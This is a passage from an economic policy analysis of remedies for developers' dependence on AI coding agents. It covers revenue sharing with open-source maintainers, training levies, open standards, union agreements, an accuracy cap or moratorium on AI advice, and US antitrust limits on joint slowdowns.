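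Working without AI for half a day a month reduces output by far less, about 1.2% when AI doubles productivity. A firm might well accept that loss on its own, because it benefits from having somebody who can repair a failed system. It might well review its payment code carefully for the same reason. It has less reason to maintain skills that mainly benefit other employers.

If all its rivals set aside the same weekly day, the firm would no longer lose customers to them for doing so. But rival firms, unlike colleagues on a team, can't see who is keeping to the practice.

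## Agreements between firms and action by governments

Rival firms can all pay into a fund without monitoring each other's developers, and a government can tax or subsidise firms based on records it can audit. Most remedies beyond a single firm therefore use money and contracts rather than rules about how developers work. Each remedy addresses a particular loss, so paying maintainers, for example, doesn't help juniors find a first job.

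### Paying open-source maintainers

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* proposes a "Spotify for open source", in which AI platforms would share subscription revenue with the maintainers of the packages their agents use. Agents already identify the packages they import, so platforms could collect audited usage data cheaply and without intruding much on users' privacy.

Counting installations isn't enough to decide how to divide the money. Suppose two subscribers each contribute $1. One runs automated builds that install package A 99 times, and the other installs package B once. If the platform pools the money and pays by installation, A's maintainer gets $1.98 and B's gets two cents. If it divides each subscriber's dollar among the packages that subscriber used, each maintainer gets $1. Dividing each contribution separately also discourages fraud, because a fake account can't direct more money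 to a package than it pays in.

Packages also depend on other packages. An agent that needs to draw a chart may choose one package and install thirty, most of them small pieces of infrastructure that few users have heard of. Paying only for the chosen package would leave out the other maintainers, who already get little attention, but paying equally for all thirty would reward anyone who split one package into ten.

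A fee for each installation would give platforms a reason to have agents write code instead of installing a package. A fixed share of revenue avoids this, since the platform pays the same amount whatever its agents install. But a platform that shares revenue while its rivals don't has higher costs, so the scheme probably needs an agreement among platforms or a law.

Large AI platforms don't appear to have adopted such a scheme. If 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month and platforms shared 5% of that revenue, maintainers would receive $120 million a year.

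The largest joint grant so far is about a tenth of that. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS, which contributed $2.5 million, says the fund will provide tools, automation and training to help projects keep pace with vulnerability reports from AI models. The money therefore helps maintainers with the extra work but doesn't make up for the attention and customers they lose.

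Individual companies also fund open source. *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Miricioiu, 2026) reports that Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, raised its annual open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million. Sentry also launched the Open Source Pledge, whose members promise to give at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. If companies employing a million developers joined, they would give at least $2 billion a year, but a company can use the same packages without joining.

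Public funding avoids this free riding because companies can't opt out of the taxes that pay for it. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds work on widely used open-source software, had put more than €23 million into about 60 projects by late 2024. A public fund can also support packages that sponsors overlook. Google's AI Studio and the hosting company Vercel announced sponsorships of Tailwind within days of its layoffs making news in January 2026, but few maintainers of obscure packages could attract that much publicity.

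Grants and revenue sharing work better together. According to Koren and colleagues' formulas, when 70% of use goes through AI, users would be as well off as before if grants supplied a fifth of maintainers' original earnings and each AI-mediated user brought in a fifth as much revenue as a direct user. Sustaining the original number of new projects would take far more money.

### Training levies and qualifications

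In the earlier training example, a trained junior is worth $60,000 more to an employer than they are paid, but one in four leaves for a rival, so on average $15,000 of the benefit goes to rivals. A levy on all software employers could fund a $15,000 grant to a firm for each junior it trains. The firm would then train a junior whenever the cost was below $60,000, which is also when training benefits the industry as a whole. With one new junior for every 20 developers, the levy would come to $750 per developer a year. A grant of $25,000 would be too large, because firms would spend up to $70,000 on training worth only $60,000.

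Real levies have been much less precise. Since April 2017, large British employers have paid 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million, and in England they can reclaim the money for apprenticeship training. Apprenticeship starts in England fell from 494,900 in the year before the change to 375,800 in the year after it, and were 339,600 in 2023/24. The government changed other funding rules at the same time, so the levy may not have caused the whole decline. Starts by people under 19 fell by more than a third over six years, while higher-level apprenticeships, many of them for existing staff, roughly tripled. A software levy with the same rules might also fund training for existing staff, such as management courses for senior developers.

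Quebec's experience was more encouraging. A 1995 law required larger employers to spend 1% of their payroll on training or pay the difference into a fund. Between 1997 and 2002, participation in job-related training rose more in Quebec than in Canada as a whole. However, Quebec started from a low level, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law.

An apprenticeship subsidy from general taxation could pay for the same training, but firms may change when they train people in order to claim it. The economists Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek studied a Dutch tax break for training employees over 40. Workers just above that age were 15% to 20% more likely to receive training than those just below it, mostly because employers had postponed the training until it qualified. A subsidy for additional juniors could similarly lead firms to hire fewer juniors in the year before it began.

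Neither a levy nor a subsidy would fully correct the loss in Ide's apprenticeship model, where every novice still has a job but fewer learn from the best experts. A grant for each junior would pay a weak mentor as much as a strong one. The government could pay more to firms whose former trainees do well, but it would have to wait years to identify them.

A recognised qualification would help developers prove that they can write and judge code without AI. It would also make trained juniors easier to poach, because rivals could see what they know. But juniors might accept lower pay during training if they expected other employers to value the qualification. Demand for such qualifications has been weak in software. The US body that sets engineering licence exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 after only 81 people took it in six years. An exam might attract more people if employers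 could no longer judge candidates from code that AI may have written.

### Standards, data rights and backup capacity

Open standards address vendor lock-in. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to databases, test systems and other tools. AGENTS.md is a plain text file of project instructions that many coding agents read. Since December 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has overseen both, so no single vendor controls them. Deutscher (2026) reports the foundation's latest expansion in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*.

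The European Union's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a legal right to switch providers and take their data with them, and bans switching charges from January 2027. It probably covers many hosted coding agents. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance go further, requiring banks and insurers to have exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. A bank could probably meet this requirement by planning to move to another AI vendor, which would not reduce its dependence on AI tools.

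| Measure | What a customer can keep when switching | What it can't transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connections to tools and data | Staff's knowledge of one agent's quirks |
| AGENTS.md | Written project instructions | Assurance that another agent will follow them |
| EU Data Act | Data the customer supplied or produced | The vendor's models and trade secrets |

Different agents can behave very differently under the same instructions. In Yang, He and Zhou's trial, agents loaded a file containing disclosure rules, but some followed the rules far more often than others. None of these measures restores programmers' ability to work without AI tools.

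Companies could also share backup capacity, such as open-weight models on jointly owned machines. If each of ten companies independently had a 1% chance of losing access to its agents on any given day, a reserve large enough for two companies would fall short on about one day in 24 years. But if all ten used the same vendor, one outage would affect them all, and they would need a reserve large enough for ten. Sharing therefore saves the most money among companies that use different vendors.

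Companies could jointly pay a small team to keep coding without AI, as a reserve in case they lost access to AI altogether. The team would help whichever member was in trouble. It would need regular access to each member's systems, which competing companies might refuse to give.

### Unions and professional bodies

An employer that requires staff to use agents may leave them with skills that are worth less to other employers. A union can bargain over that loss as it does over pay. In 2025, ZeniMax, a game company owned by Microsoft, agreed a contract with about 300 unionised software testers. The contract requires ZeniMax to tell the union when its use of AI may affect the testers' work, and to negotiate over the effects if the union asks. This gives testers a say but doesn't guarantee them time to practise.

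Hollywood screenwriters won a stronger right in 2023. Studios could not require them to use AI, although writers could choose to use it with the studio's consent. A similar clause for developers would address pressure from managers, but those who opted out might still have to compete with faster colleagues. Developers would also need a clause about workloads, since a right to code by hand would help little if managers set deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses a coding agent.

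In Germany, employers need the agreement of the works council, an elected body of staff, before they use technology that can monitor performance. A council could therefore refuse a leaderboard of AI use. Councils have less power over the tools themselves. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from allowing ChatGPT, partly because staff used their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did.

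Collective bargaining covers few software developers in the United States, and generally excludes freelancers. Professional bodies could set standards for everyone, including rules about reading code before release. But developers don't need a licence to work, so expulsion would do them little harm. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that liability, licensing and reputation give doctors, lawyers and engineers reasons to keep making an effort when a machine answers well. Most programming lacks at least the licensing. Governments could require licences for work on systems whose failures endanger people, but this would keep some capable developers out.

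### A moratorium and a cap on accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a far more drastic policy from their model of knowledge collapse, in which accurate AI advice leads people to learn less and so contribute less to public knowledge. The regulator adds random error to the advice. If the advice has precision *A* and the added error has precision κ, users receive advice with precision

1/(1/*A* + 1/κ)

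A temporary moratorium blocks all agentic advice until public knowledge has recovered enough to sustain itself. The regulator then allows the advice again but permanently caps its precision at the level that maximizes long-run welfare. The regulator need not add error to advice that is already less precise than the cap, and can skip the moratorium if public knowledge is still high enough. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the result by describing both phases as necessary in general.

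In the earlier hypothetical case of 10,000 people, the best cap on the precision of advice is about 0.2. Lowering the precision from 0.6 to that level requires adding error with a precision of 0.3. People then succeed 69% of the time in the long run, whereas without the cap their success rate would eventually fall to zero.

The same case gives little reason for an immediate moratorium. Even if all contributions stopped, it would take more than 1,000 periods before public knowledge fell too low to recover under the cap. By then, people would get the general part of their tasks right less than 8% of the time. If the regulator waited until that figure had fallen to 5%, the moratorium would have to last about 1,500 periods. Below about 3%, even a permanent ban would fail, because people would have too little knowledge to make further learning worthwhile.

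A moratorium of that length can still count as optimal because Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so a temporary loss has no weight, whether it lasts one year or a thousand. A government would have to take the loss into account. If agents double what developers produce, the economy loses half a year of developers' AI-assisted output during a one-year ban, and the people who bear that loss may not live to see the benefit.

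Enforcement is another difficulty. Kallel and El Louadi point out that accuracy has many dimensions and is hard to specify. A coding agent may be excellent at finding a fault and poor at judging whether the repair will cause trouble later. A regulator would want to limit advice about the user's own system without limiting general explanations, but one answer often contains both. Deliberate errors in code would also harm the people who use the software. Requiring agents to give hints would be safer, though developers could avoid the rule by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

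Everyone benefits from the cap, but each person would do better by secretly evading it, as in the ten developers' prisoner's dilemma. With public knowledge at its level under the cap, a person who used the uncapped advice would succeed about 76% of the time instead of 69%.

Countries face the same temptation. Programmers around the world draw on the same open-source code and public answers, so a country without a cap would let its companies use better agents and still benefit from the learning that a cap preserved elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that a state with a lead in AI would agree to limit it. They consider rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, more feasible than an international cap.

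Better sharing of what people learn avoids most of these problems. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better sharing always raises welfare and doesn't require anyone to give up accurate advice. Kallel and El Louadi add that AI could help by turning a one-off fix into documentation that others can use. In the payment-service example, after stopping the failures, the agent could investigate the timeout fault and draft a bug report for the developer to check. A programme that paid for such reports would need to limit payment to those that maintainers confirmed, or it would attract the kind of submissions that led curl to end its bounty.

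### What competition law allows

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits to it. If rival software companies agreed to bar their developers from using AI one day a week, they would be agreeing to produce less. Even if they intended to preserve skills, their customers could complain of higher prices and slower work.

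Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four chatbot subscribers sued the companies on 18 September 2026, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, and that they did so largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three publicly supported the proposals. The plaintiffs say that subscribers get less for their money as a result.

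*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. But a company in a collective action problem has little reason to act alone. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't create the wider deliberation that is now missing. A software employer that limits agents while its rivals don't is in a similar position.

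The companies disagreed about how much legal protection they needed. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies could start work without waiting for an exemption. The lawsuit shows that even public statements of support can lead to litigation, whatever the court decides.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) summarises their anonymous answers but gives no counts. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many of them wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One expert suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law. Another warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of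 safety.

One panellist cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The court rejected that defence. A developers' association could probably publish a standard for reviewing code, but a rule forbidding members to undercut one another would be much harder to defend legally.

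Companies have little official guidance. The agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and, in February 2026, asked for comments on a replacement, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were still working on it in July.

An antitrust exemption looks politically difficult. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes one attempt to create one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity in seeking both regulation and exemptions, and its *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar response from the administration. The suspicion is reasonable,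 since a joint slowdown could protect the leading companies from newer rivals.

Other remedies carry different antitrust risks. Employers could reduce free riding on training by agreeing not to hire one another's staff, but Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over such agreements in 2015. Platforms that shared revenue with maintainers might face less legal risk if they followed the example of music licensing. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the joint licences composers sell through collecting societies were not automatically illegal, because licensing each song separately would be impractical. Unions can generally bargain over working conditions without breaking antitrust law. Rival companies can jointly ask a government for a levy or a rule, so it is often safer for them to coordinate through a law than through a private agreement.

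### The case for leaving adoption alone

If AI tools keep improving and vendors keep competing, intervention may do more harm than dependence. Competition limits price rises and gives customers alternatives when a vendor fails. Better tools could check code more reliably and maintain packages that volunteers abandon. Where AI-assisted work is already more valuable than an expert's unaided work, forcing people to maintain old skills is like making programmers practise machine code.

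For most firms, the risk of losing AI is a weak reason for extensive practice without it, though it could justify a few drills. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a firm's developers produce 10 units a year with AI and 5 without it, but would produce only 2.5 without it if they had lost half their skill. Practising without AI one day a week reduces output by 1 unit a year when AI is available, and perhaps preserves the full skill. In a year without AI, that skill would add 2.5 units. The practice is worthwhile only if the chance of losing AI for a whole year is above about 29% each year. Half a day a month would reduce output much less, and would be worthwhile at a chance of about 5% if it preserved the same skill, which is doubtful.

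Kallel and El Louadi recall the warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful, and similar fears about printing and the internet. They think this record should lower confidence in any new prediction of decline. They add that AI could be different because earlier tools mostly stored and transmitted ideas, whereas agents can replace the reasoning itself.

Governments can also choose badly. A levy may subsidise training that firms would have provided anyway, and a standard may preserve a poor design. Officials who try to protect today's skills may protect the wrong ones, since nobody knows which ones developers will still need in ten years. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* argues against slowing AI adoption, because the benefits are too large, and for paying maintainers instead.

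The argument is strongest when the people who choose to delegate also bear the loss and can change their minds. Competition between vendors doesn't lead a firm to consider how much the juniors it trains will be worth to other employers, and a better agent doesn't replace the income a maintainer used to get from readers of the documentation. Waiting for more evidence also does less harm with some losses than with others. A government can start funding an important package after its maintainer asks for help, but a shortage of developers with five years' experience would take roughly five years or more to fix.

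### Prevention and reversal

Changing incentives can prevent dependence while people still have their skills, but reversing dependence requires helping people who have lost those skills or never had them. The table groups the remedies by whether they prevent or reverse dependence.

| Remedy | Can it prevent dependence? | Can it reverse dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing and grants for maintainers | Yes, by keeping people at work on shared packages | Partly, if new maintainers can learn abandoned code |
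| Training levies and subsidies | Yes, by keeping junior jobs worthwhile for firms | Slowly, while enough experts remain to teach |
| Qualifications without AI | Partly, if employers reward them | Partly, by giving people a reason to relearn |
| Standards and data rights | Only dependence on one vendor | Only dependence on one vendor |
| Shared AI backup | No, though it limits harm from outages | No |
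| Union agreements | Partly, by limiting compulsory use | Partly, if they secure paid time to relearn |
| Accuracy cap | Yes in the model, if enforceable | Only while enough public knowledge remains |
| Moratorium | Not by itself, once AI use resumes | Yes in the model, but possibly very slowly |

A loan may be enough to support a developer who has lost the skill but would earn more in the long run by regaining it. In Lambiotte's model, if AI-assisted work is worth 60% of an expert's and relearning is ten times slower than in the base case, the developer would earn less than before for about 46 weeks. A loan could cover the total shortfall, about 12 weeks of an expert's earnings, and the developer could repay it from their higher income afterwards. Banks may be as reluctant to lend to these developers as they are to trainees in Ide's model, so a government could offer the loan itself and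 collect repayments as a share of income.
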